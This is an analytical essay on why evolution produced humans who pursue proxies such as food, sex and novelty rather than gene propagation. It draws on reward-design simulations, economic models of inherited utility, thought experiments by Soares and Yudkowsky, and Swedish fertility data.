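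Cosmides and Tooby could reply that such a planner must already have a working mind. Before the farmer could reason about alleles, she had to survive childhood, learn a language and get some idea of what is dangerous, and she did all this without thinking about her grandchildren. This seems right. A mind that started with only the goal of spreading genes could not learn everything else by checking its results, but a mind with the usual evolved equipment could have that goal as well.

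The same distinction matters to an engineer who wants a machine to spread genes. If she trained it by reward, she would have to reward something she could measure before the training ended, such as births within a year, and the signal would reflect only those births. She could instead simulate a population and count alleles after a thousand generations, but that signal would measure only the simulated population. Or she could give the machine a model of population genetics and program it to choose whichever plan the model predicts will do best, which does not require measuring the real outcome. She would still have to make the farmer's choices about copies, dates and risk.

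### Whether a genome could install the concept

Even if no signal could train a brain to want to spread genes, the genome might build a brain that already wanted to. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that this is possible for any goal that involves a learned concept.

Turner begins with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn what trees are during training, and nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will hold that concept or how they will encode it. The engineer therefore cannot write a rule before training that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and prefers higher numbers. A genome is in a similar position, because it is complete before the brain has learned anything. Each brain will probably store a concept such as death in a place and form that no gene could anticipate.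 Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and then produces fear. He says the same of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and other people's status.

Sensory wiring, by contrast, is predictable. The cells that carry signals from the retina are in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could specify a circuit that responds to a baby's face and triggers a reward. Turner thinks genes specify fairly simple things like this, along with the brain's general layout and the way it learns, and that people's values develop from these through experience.

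Turner argues that a circuit could not reliably find a concept by looking where it ends up in most brains, because people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. If caring about other people depended on a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person, people born blind would lose whatever the circuit contributed. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way round the problem at less than 4 per cent, raised it to about 8 per cent after talking to another researcher, Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

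Several commenters think this is much too low. One argues that crude detectors that work for a short time are enough to solve the problem. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays near it, which is nearly always its mother. It learns what she looks like and from then on follows her in particular. The detector can make mistakes, and chicks have become attached to humans and even to gliders, but it still links an inherited motive to something the chick had to learn. Another commenter points to bodily states such as hunger and fear. Animals regulated these states long before they had complex brains, and a brain that learns to predict them will connect them with its new concepts, as when the sight of an armed stranger triggers an old fear response. Turner replies that the chick's case relies on things it can directly see, and asks what evidence there is that bodily signals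 give genes access to abstract concepts.

The commenters may well be right about mothers, food and danger, but their methods would not work for gene propagation, because each needs a cue that regularly accompanies its target. A mother is large and close by, and an empty stomach produces hunger. When an allele's share of the gene pool rises from 10 to 12 per cent, there is nothing to see and nobody's body changes. People can perceive events that usually accompany gene propagation, such as the birth of a child, but a motive based on that cue would be directed at the child.

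*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post that attacks the comparison between evolution and AI training, similarly argues that genes plainly can't guarantee that an organism will want a highly abstract goal as an adult, whatever its environment. A goal about molecules would be even harder, according to the post, because DNA would somehow have to encode both the concept of a molecule and the idea that one particular molecule should become as common as possible.

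The post also suggests that a simpler concept would do, that of passing on one's traits. Selection favours the inheritance of traits, and a body that made spare copies of its genome in every cell would gain nothing by it, so wanting to pass on one's traits would be much the same as wanting to pass on one's genes. Our ancestors could have understood the simpler concept, since they could see that children resemble their parents, and it is probably the closest anyone could have come to the idea of passing on genes before genetics. But a parent who wanted her children to take after her might be just as pleased if they learned her trade and her jokes, and she would have no reason to value a full sibling's child at exactly half of one of her own.

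Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had the idea of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, which has led some people to think that this is the only reason people didn't evolve to want it. They suggest that if the idea had been present in human brains from birth, selection could easily have made people want it, and people would now choose their food by working out what was best for their genes. The usual reply is that plenty of people today understand inclusive genetic fitness and still want ice cream. That is true, but it doesn't address what selection would have done over many generations in which people had the concept.

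A better reply is that the suggestion assumes the hardest part, which is that genes could have built the concept into every brain, at a place that other genes could link to motives. Turner's difficulty would not arise if genes could do that, but nobody has explained how they could. If people had instead learned the concept from one another, as they do now, selection could have acted on it only indirectly, through inherited differences in how readily people who understood the concept came to care about it.

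Turner's argument allows for such differences. *The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics to criticise the wider theory of values that he developed with Quintin Pope. If values are heritable, genetic differences account for some of the differences between people's values, and this could be true even if no gene specified a value. For instance, a gene that made people more anxious might make them more likely to value security.

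An inherited readiness to adopt gene propagation as a goal could spread in this way now that the concept exists. Suppose one person in a thousand has it, passes it on to all their children, and has 20 per cent more children than other people. Half the population would have it after about 38 generations, or roughly a thousand years, but Hamilton published his papers on inclusive fitness little more than sixty years ago.

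## Why selection builds substitute goals

Even if genes could build a brain that wanted to spread them, they might spread further in brains that wanted food, sex and status instead. These are proxies, meaning things a mind pursues that correlated with reproduction in past environments. A thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests why a designer might have to give a machine aims of its own.

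Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and you can sleep until then in a capsule that needs power and protection for about four centuries. You could build a fixed shelter, but it couldn't move if someone wanted to build a motorway there. Dennett's alternative is a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and avoids danger. You can't give it orders while you sleep, and you can't list in advance everything it will meet, especially if other sleepers have robots that compete with yours for fuel and water. So the robot has to make its own plans and decide when to cooperate with other robots. Some of its plans may be bad for you, and another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you for some other cause.

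Dennett thinks people are in the robot's position and genes in the sleeper's. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, since the biology behind it isn't controversial. He accepts that natural selection, unlike the robot's designer, has no foresight.

The comparison with Dennett's robot explains why an agent needs subsidiary goals that nobody planned, but not why people lack the ultimate goal. The robot still has the ultimate goal of keeping its owner alive and works out its other goals from that, whereas most people don't work out what to eat from a wish to spread their genes. To explain the difference, we need to know why an agent might serve a goal better by wanting something else.

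### Choosing a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the designer's problem mathematically, developing a framework that Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had put forward earlier. A reward function turns an agent's experiences into numbers, and the agent learns to behave in whatever way brings it the largest total. The designer wants the agent to have high fitness, and has to find the reward function that leads to it:

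best *r* = the *r* in *R* with the highest E[*F*(*h*)]

- *r* is a reward function, and *R* is the set of reward functions that this agent could use.
- *h* is a history, which records everything the agent observes and does in one lifetime while it learns from *r*.
- *F* is the fitness function, which gives each history a number, such as how many young the agent had.
- E is the average over the environments in which the agent might find itself, and over its luck in each.

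The agent's senses, memory and learning method stay the same. Only the reward function varies, and the agent learns from *r* without using *F*.

One reward function in *R* rewards fitness itself, for example by giving one unit at each birth and nothing at any other time. The best function in *R* can't do worse, since the designer could always choose this one. Whether another function does better depends on the agent's limitations, and Singh and colleagues ran two simulations to find out.

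In one of them, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two of the four corners had boxes. When food was available, every closed box contained some, but the agent had to open the box and eat in the next step, before the prey escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Every meal counted as one unit of fitness. The agent had to learn by trial and error how to reach the boxes.

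Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of each box. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. These rewards worked best when the food came late:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
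|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

An agent with the best reward function received a reward of −0.05 for most of its life, and opening a box gave it a higher reward even if the box was empty. It therefore kept opening empty boxes, and by the time food arrived it already knew how to reach it. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, because the trip took less time on average than an open box took to close. Agents rewarded only for eating usually waited beside one box. The best reward function led to more meals than rewarding only eating in both versions of the experiment, and in the version where food was always available, it gave a positive reward for opening a box.

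These agents had little time and little foresight. The fitness function counted all meals equally, but the agents valued a reward 1 per cent less for each step of delay. To them, a meal a hundred steps away was worth 37 per cent of a meal now, and a meal 10,000 steps away was worth practically nothing.

The other simulation tested an agent with a poor memory. It lived on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square. It planned using a model of its world that it built from experience, but the model included only what the agent could observe at that moment, so the agent couldn't keep track of which corridors it had just searched.

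Here the reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty score was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last did the same thing in the same situation. An action repeated on the next step scored 0, and one last taken ten steps earlier scored 0.9. Singh and colleagues varied the weights on the two parts and averaged the results over 200 runs.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
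|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward function found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before. It did far worse than an agent with no rewards. The most successful agent was rewarded mainly for doing things it hadn't done recently, so it kept moving from corridor to corridor. It also needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would usually have ignored the worms it found.

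Rewarding fitness directly would work as well as rewarding proxies for an agent without these limitations. According to Singh and colleagues, it would lead to the best behaviour if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging world and could perceive, remember and learn everything relevant. Even then, the agent might lose a lot of fitness while learning, so proxies would lose their advantage completely only if learning took up a negligible part of its life.

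Singh and colleagues chose the inputs to the reward functions partly because they expected those inputs to help. They also searched for the best functions directly, without simulating genes or mutations, although they cite others who had used evolutionary search to find reward functions, including David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991). Their results therefore show which rewards selection would favour in these worlds, but not how readily such rewards would evolve. The simulations did give one advantage to agents that wanted only fitness. These agents knew at once when they had eaten, so they could observe their fitness directly, which no animal can do.

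### Why the proxy has to last

A designer might hope to use proxies as a temporary aid, so that the agent would pursue fitness once it had learned enough. Engineers sometimes add *shaping rewards* for this purpose. These can speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most in the long run, and their influence fades as the agent learns.

Singh and colleagues point out that a temporary reward for opening boxes would have been useless if it had worn off before the food arrived. In the world of worms and corridors, shaping rewards couldn't have helped even in principle. An agent that wanted only to eat got stuck by following the plan that looked best under its faulty model, and shaping rewards don't change which plan looks best. The agent needed a lasting wish for novelty, strong enough to override its wish to eat.

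Animals seem to have lasting wishes of this kind. In experiments that Singh and colleagues describe, monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating. The taste for exploration lasts even when no food follows, whereas a taste learned because exploring led to food, as some psychologists had suggested, would fade. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings rewards.

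### What an inherited taste adds to experience

Economists have reached similar conclusions about utility, a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to a firm's owner and the individual to its manager. The owner leaves many decisions to the manager, who knows more about the daily business, and writes a contract that rewards him for deciding well. Similarly, someone looking for berries knows where they are growing this year, which no inherited instinct could have specified. But she may never learn from her own life that a varied diet leads to more surviving children. An inherited liking for variety can reflect what happened to many generations of her ancestors.

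Robson and Robalino then ask why people don't just want offspring and find out by observation what produces them. Their answer is that nobody has enough offspring to learn from. Suppose a person has two ways of life to choose from:

| | Chance of one offspring | Chance of two | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Way B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

A person who wants only offspring tries each way once and then commits herself to the one that produced more, tossing a coin if the numbers are equal. A wins the trial with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, B wins with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. She therefore ends up with B one time in three, and the expected number of offspring falls to

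2/3 × 1.67 + 1/3 × 1.33 = 1.56

Someone with an inherited taste for A always chooses it and can expect 1.67. After ten generations, their line would be about twice as large as that of someone who experiments. A person who tried each way three times would still choose wrongly about a fifth of the time, and few people get the chance to try that often.

The inherited taste never fails in this example because A is always better. If A and B changed places every few generations, selection couldn't keep up, and people would do better to experiment. It is often best for people to inherit tastes for the things that stay valuable and learn the things that change. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies people who repeatedly choose among gambles with unknown odds. If their utility reflects how many offspring each outcome can be expected to produce, a simple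 rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any odds, even though they have no beliefs about probability. The agents in the box world combined inheritance and learning in a similar way. Their reward function reflected the fact that food is always in boxes, and they learned where the boxes were.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary work, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of behaviour. People may well have nothing as tidy as a single utility function. But this does little to weaken the case for proxies, because separate mechanisms, such as disgust at dung, would also depend on proxies.

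Robson and Robalino also argue that utility exists as activity in the brain and that, because this activity is noisy, utility should adapt to circumstances. They use this to explain why people like things to keep improving and soon get used to gains. If they are right, no fixed level of a proxy such as wealth would keep a person satisfied.

### Appetites that correct mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider people who want descendants but misjudge how their actions affect the number. In this model, appetites for food and sex are useful only because people make such mistakes. If people fully understood the causes and the odds, those who wanted only to maximise their expected number of descendants would do strictly better than those who also wanted to eat and have sex.

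Suppose a forager has found some food that is risky to collect. If she goes for it and eats, she has a probability *p* of surviving long enough to reproduce, and if she goes without, the probability is *q*. She wants to survive, and gives that a utility of 1. She may also get a utility of *y* from eating, whatever happens afterwards. She eats if

her estimate of *p* + *y* > her estimate of *q*

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 on each occasion, and the forager always judges it correctly. The value of *q* is always 1/3, but she has no useful information about it, and her estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

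If she has no appetite (*y* is 0), she survives half the time. Say *p* is 0.5 and she estimates *q* at 0.7. She goes without, which is a mistake, because her real chance without food is only 0.33. If *y* is 1/3, she eats, because 0.5 + 1/3 is more than 0.7. Sometimes the appetite makes her eat when she would have been safer going without, as when *p* is 0.2 and she estimates *q* at 0.4. But it helps more than it hurts, and she now survives 52.5 per cent of the time.

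No other value of *y* does better. When she is undecided, her estimate of *q* equals *p* + *y*. The estimate can't be more than 1, so on those occasions *p* lies between 0 and 1 − *y*, and its average is (1 − *y*)/2. If this average is higher than the true value of *q*, a slightly stronger appetite would improve her chances, and if it is lower, a slightly weaker one would. The best appetite therefore satisfies

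(1 − *y*)/2 = 1/3

which gives *y* = 1/3. An appetite of 1, as strong as her wish to survive, would make her eat every time and bring her survival rate back down to 50 per cent.

The best strength for an appetite thus depends on the mistakes people make in close decisions. An act can be very important without needing an appetite of its own. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people who like sex, and know that courtship leads to it, don't need to enjoy courtship. But people can't stop themselves from blinking for long, however good the reason seems. They seldom have reliable evidence that it would be wise not to blink, so it is better that their opinions have little influence on whether they do.

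Samuelson and Swinkels think it would have been much harder for selection to correct the beliefs instead. Small mutations can make people like carrots slightly more or less, and those whose choices turn out best will leave more descendants, however complicated the effects of carrots are. A brain born with knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would need a huge number of coordinated changes. Samuelson and Swinkels also estimate that the basic rules of grammar fit into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still be a worse guide than taste.

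The argument depends on the model's assumption that the forager has to turn all her evidence into estimates by the same rule, even though her evidence about *p* is perfect and her evidence about *q* is worthless. If selection could fit a separate rule to each kind of evidence, appetites would be unnecessary. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that people meet far more kinds of situation than any brain could have separate rules for, which seems right.

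### When the environment changes

An appetite that suits one environment can do harm in another. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that the forager's chance of surviving if she misses a meal rises from 1/3 to 0.9. The table shows how often she survives in each environment if she guesses *q* at random and if she knows it.

| True value of *q* | Her estimate of *q* | No appetite | Appetite of 1/3 |
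|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Random guess | 50.0 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| 1/3 | Correct | 55.6 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| 0.9 | Random guess | 78.3 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| 0.9 | Correct | 90.5 per cent | 84.9 per cent |

In the new environment, the appetite lowers a guessing forager's survival rate by 13 percentage points. Learning the truth helps her a lot, but the appetite still makes her take risks for food she doesn't need. Samuelson and Swinkels give a similar explanation of why many people struggle not to overeat.

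Knowledge can also make an appetite harmful in the environment where it evolved. A forager who knew that *q* was 1/3 would survive 55.6 per cent of the time without an appetite. With the old appetite she would eat every time and survive only 50 per cent of the time, because the appetite would correct for a mistake she no longer made.

Selection would eventually change the appetite. When *q* is 0.9, the formula gives a best value for *y* of −0.8, a strong aversion to eating in these circumstances. With this aversion, even a forager who guessed would survive about 90 per cent of the time. But, as with the germination of seeds, the change would come slowly and through deaths, and if the environment changed again in the meantime, the appetite might never catch up.

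The agents in the box world could find boxes in any corner because they learned the locations for themselves. But during the first half of their lives they ran between empty boxes, which helped them only because food arrived there later. If the food had appeared in the middle of the grid instead, their reward function would still have drawn them to the boxes. Contraception similarly separates another proxy, sex, from its usual result, having children.

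A badly chosen proxy can fail even if the environment stays the same. Some of the reward functions that Singh and colleagues tested made agents keep both boxes open more often than the best function did, but these agents didn't take the time to eat. A well-known textbook on reinforcement learning warns designers against using rewards to tell an agent how to achieve something. In many cases, an agent has learned to reach the subgoals its designer rewarded but never learned to reach the final goal. Singh and colleagues think the warning is still sound for designers who rely on hunches. They avoided the problem by testing thousands of functions and keeping the one that led to the most meals. But such a search tests a reward function only in the environments it includes, and natural selection has tested human appetites only in past environments.

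Regretting an appetite doesn't prove that it has failed in this way. Suppose hunters judge the dangers of a hunt well but the risk of famine badly. They should trust their judgement about whether to go hunting, but usually eat any meat in front of them, even when they think they don't need it. A very strong liking for meat would make them eat it, but would also send them on hunts they rightly consider too dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a moderate liking can work better if the sight of uneaten meat also makes people uncomfortable, because a hunter who stays at home sees no meat and so feels no discomfort. As a result, someone might eat a steak in a restaurant and wish he had never gone in. He would be torn in this way even in the environment where the appetite evolved, and would leave more descendants because of it.

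## What people want and how many children they have

What people want and how well they spread their genes are separate questions. A woman who loves children may have eight without ever thinking about her genes, and a man obsessed with his bloodline may be infertile. Researchers who study behaviour count descendants, while writers who ask what people want mostly use thought experiments, because in ordinary life anyone who has a child also passes on genes.

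### An offer that a gene maximiser would accept

Soares asked whether people would agree to die so that something made of their atoms could spread their genes as much as those atoms allow. People might refuse simply because they want to live. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares partly answers this objection by saying he would eagerly accept if the replacement instead pursued his "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought it through. But he expects that such a replacement would soon bring him back to life, and people who accepted the genetic version could not count on being revived.

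Many parents say they would die to save one child, who carries half of their genes. If their reason were to spread their genes, they should be even more willing to die if a replacement would then have thousands of children carrying their genes, but probably few would be.

Soares's other offer, to replace the enjoyment of scenery with a more efficient module, has a similar weakness. Someone might refuse it because people with no taste for beauty attract fewer partners. Soares therefore supposes that the module also makes its owner attractive enough to offset the loss exactly. He asks anyone who still refuses to notice whether they are estimating how many children they and their relatives will have, or defending something they love.

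Someone who refuses such offers does not have gene propagation as an overriding aim. He may still give it some weight, just as a man who wouldn't die to make his heirs rich may still like money. Smaller offers would be more informative. A researcher could ask people how much they would pay for a child with their genes to be born to a stranger abroad, if they would never meet or hear of the child. Someone who would pay nothing probably doesn't want gene propagation for its own sake.

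### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares use a gentler case in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery that prevents every illness and lengthens healthy life, without changing their character. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would use it once it was cheap and reliable. They infer that people like having children and families but do not care about propagating DNA.

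Nobody has to die in this case, but the treatment gives parents something they want very much in exchange for the DNA. A parent who accepts shows only that she cares more about her child's health than about passing on her DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that most people don't care about genetic fitness "at all, in the deep sense", but testing that would require a treatment with no benefit. Some infertile couples spend years trying to have a child from their own eggs and sperm when they could use a donor's. Relatedness seems to matter to them, although they may just want a child who looks like them.

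*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post published in January 2026, objects that the case tests for the wrong kind of gene. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working product. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of, named after Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of inheritance without knowing about DNA. According to the post, natural selection acts on Mendelian genes, which is why a body gains nothing from spare copies of its DNA. Parents who accept children without DNA may therefore give up nothing that selection favours.

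The post is right about selection, but whether this answers Yudkowsky and Soares depends on what the treated children would pass on, which their example doesn't specify. The new machinery might copy each family's heredity, so that a woman's grandchildren could inherit her nose and temper. Her Mendelian genes would then survive, and her consent to the treatment wouldn't be evidence that she didn't want to spread them. But if every treated child received the same standard machinery, her grandchildren would inherit no more from her than from a stranger. A parent who would accept the first version but refuse the second wants to pass on heritable traits, whether or not DNA carries them.

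The post also claims that most people want a future with many people who are "morphologically and functionally similar to themselves", and that this amounts to wanting their genes to spread. But a stranger's children are also very similar to us in form and function, so someone with this wish could be content with any populous human future, even if neither she nor her relatives had children. The wish comes close to wanting her genes to spread if that means more copies of the genes all humans share, but not if it means her own variants of genes becoming more common relative to others, which is what selection changes.

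Sperm donation can test whether people aim to spread their genes, regardless of what genes are made of, because a donor's children inherit his traits just as the children he raises do. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people compete for promotions and Ivy League places far more than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Sperm banks pay donors, but a man whose main aim was to spread his genes would gladly pay to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

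They give no figures for donors, and whether men queue to donate sperm is an imperfect test of how much they want to spread their genes. Many men wouldn't pass a bank's medical screening, and others may fear that unknown children will trace them one day. But a man who stays away out of fear cares more about his privacy than about passing on his genes. Men who father ten children through a bank pass on as many genes as men who raise ten, with a tiny fraction of the money and effort. The lack of a queue therefore suggests that most men want to raise children, or want sex or a family, more than they want to pass on their traits.

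Soares considers the counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have made any such change. A strong desire to donate to sperm banks is a plausible exception. It would be a small change, and a healthy man who had it could leave dozens of children, but sperm banks are too recent for selection to have spread the desire.

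Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a few people may really want to spread their genes, though they suspect that some people who try to have as many children as possible only want to beat the competition. A theory can also change what someone wants. In a comment on Soares's post, Alex Flint describes people who wrongly believe in early adulthood that they ultimately value money, and who act more and more as if they did by the end of their lives. Someone who reads that he exists to spread his genes might likewise start wanting to, but that aim would come from his reading.

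### Whether small families pay off later

The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the worldwide rate was about 2.25, roughly one child fewer than in 1990. In more than half of all countries the rate was below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself, and in South Korea it was 0.75.

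Low fertility alone doesn't prove that people are failing to spread their genes, because parents in rich countries might be following something like the farmer's plan Q. If two well-educated children eventually have more descendants than five poorly educated ones, a small family could be the better way to spread genes. Several theorists have built models in which this happens.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status, and a tendency to have fewer children for the sake of both, because richer and better-connected children used to survive more often and have more children themselves. In a modern economy, almost every child survives and almost everyone can afford to have children, but schooling and training bring ever higher wages. Parents therefore keep investing in each child long after further investment has stopped adding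 descendants. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people now have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness.

There is little data for deciding between these explanations. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour in the light of natural selection, have tended to assume that people in industrial societies don't maximise fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption may partly explain why they have studied such societies less than small-scale ones.

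Kaplan's own team studied men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the early 1990s. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan for structured interviews with a representative sample of 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over 50, most of whom would have finished having children. The results appeared in 1995. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, list the Albuquerque research as one of several studies in which children from small families did better in education or wealth, but were no more likely to survive and had no more children. They criticise its sample as opportunistic because men were recruited at service stations. The study also followed descendants only as far as the men's children, so it could not have detected a benefit that first appeared among the grandchildren.

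Goodman and colleagues could follow families for much longer. They studied 13,672 people, who were everyone born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden from 1915 to 1929 except emigrants and those they could not trace. Hospital and census records gave the size and social position of the family each person grew up in. National registers listed these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, by which time nearly all of their grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born.

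Small families helped children succeed. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families with seven or more, after adjustment for social position and circumstances at birth. They were also much more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off, and some of it lasted to the original parents' great-grandchildren.

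It did not give those parents more descendants. To measure long-term success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant of a person in the Uppsala group would have, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person, and added up the results. For example, a granddaughter of 25 who could expect 1.8 children would add 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, while her mother, at 60, would add nothing. This total rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had. It would have levelled off or fallen among the largest families if medium-sized families had been best. People in the group had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximised this total.

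| What Goodman and colleagues counted | Correlation with long-term success | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.84 | 71 per cent |
| Grandchildren | 0.97 | 94 per cent |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.73 | 53 per cent |

The number of great-grandchildren is a weaker predictor because many had not been born by 2009, which made families that had children young look more successful than they were. The number of children predicts much more in the Swedish study than in the Swiss genealogies, where it explained 28 per cent of the variation. The Swedish study covers a shorter period with fewer early deaths, and it counts people who moved elsewhere in the country.

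People from families of seven or more children did slightly better on this measure, by 0.12 standard deviations, than people from families of one or two. Each surviving child from a large family was therefore at least as good a source of later descendants as one from a small family. More children died young in large families, but not nearly enough to cancel the difference in family size.

This is strong evidence against the idea that having fewer children in twentieth-century Sweden led to more descendants within four generations. It can't rule out a later benefit, because Goodman and colleagues assumed that descendants of the same age, sex and number of children would all reproduce at the national rates of 2009. If inherited wealth saved some families in a famine in 2100, the measure would not include that benefit. The study also compared different families, so it could not show what would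 have happened if the same couple had had another child. Some parents may have stopped at two because of poor health, and a third child might not have thrived.

Goodman and colleagues noticed that poorer families had children younger. Short generations help a family line spread in a growing population, but they speed its decline in a shrinking one. If every couple has 1.8 children who survive, each generation is nine tenths the size of the one before. Over a century, a line with four generations shrinks to 66 per cent of its original size, while a line with three shrinks to 73 per cent. Commenters on Cannell's post who thought that late parenthood makes the loss from small families worse were therefore mistaken about shrinking populations.

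### Limits on family size before contraception

One popular explanation of low fertility is that people evolved to want sex, sex used to lead to children, and contraception broke the connection. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this as "adaptive lag", the hypothesis that selection never shaped people's minds to choose the best family size.

Sotala objects that a desire for sex was never enough to pass on genes, because a baby needs years of care and parents who did not want another child could always kill it or let it die. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He thinks people evolved separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with many desires unrelated to children, and that circumstances determine how people balance them. Foragers have to carry small children from camp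 to camp and want few, while farmers can put children to work and want many. Sotala takes up a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, people who stop at one or two children are balancing the same desires as their ancestors did. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them.

French couples began to have smaller families in the eighteenth century, long before the pill, which supports Sotala against the simplest version of the argument about contraception. His contrast between foragers and farmers is less certain. A large comparison by Campbell and Wood (1988) suggested no significant difference in average fertility between foragers, small-scale gardeners and farmers, but Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) reopened the question.

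Even if people have always limited their families, they may not have done so in a way that left them more descendants. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reviews populations that had not yet gone through the long fall in death and birth rates that accompanies economic development. Children in large families were often more likely to die, but rarely by so much that parents would have had more surviving children from fewer births. Jones and Bliege Bird (2013), in *The marginal valuation of fertility*, note that children demand enough of their parents that one would expect an intermediate number to be best, but that studies of humans have seldom found one.

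How much another birth adds to a woman's reproductive success may depend on her family's resources. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow three generations. Each additional birth added less to a woman's reproductive success than the one before in landless families, but not in families that owned land.

These findings complicate the claim that human behaviour matched reproductive success until modern technology arrived. Parents may never have chosen family sizes especially well. In most of these populations they didn't need to, because breastfeeding, illness and hunger spaced births widely, and a couple who had all the children they could manage would have been close to the best number. A couple in Stockholm today can choose any number from none to ten or more, and the other things they want affect that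 number far more.

Sotala's view is therefore compatible with the view that the desires that served as proxies for reproduction now promote it less well. Desires can stay the same and still lead to fewer descendants than before, as happened to the forager whose appetite had suited scarce food. Sotala accepts this in reply to a commenter. He disputes only the stronger claim that people now behave in a way completely at odds with what selection favoured. He is right to dispute it, since most people still have children and take great trouble to keep them alive.

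### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks that arguments about what people want miss the point. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", criticising a detail of a design while ignoring the design's score. Here the score is the 10,000-fold lead of humans over a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we should expect to find traces of other species that became intelligent and died out, such as the remains of clever dinosaurs or cities built by early relatives of elephants. Cannell adds that some people do consciously pursue something like genetic success, and gives the old nobility and their bloodlines as an example. If everyone else stopped reproducing, these people's genes would become more common.

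The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans may be the only species on Earth that ever reached this stage, and one case can't show how such cases usually end. The nobles are doubtful evidence too. A lord who left the whole estate to his eldest son and sent his daughters to convents preserved a title, but he probably spread his genes less than he could have.

The world's population has grown from about a billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, but this growth is little evidence of how strongly people want children or how well they turn opportunities into births. Women had more children on average in 1800 than they do now, and the population grew because far fewer children died. Better food, clean water and vaccines could have the same effect on a species with no interest in its genes, provided that it liked children and disliked seeing them die.

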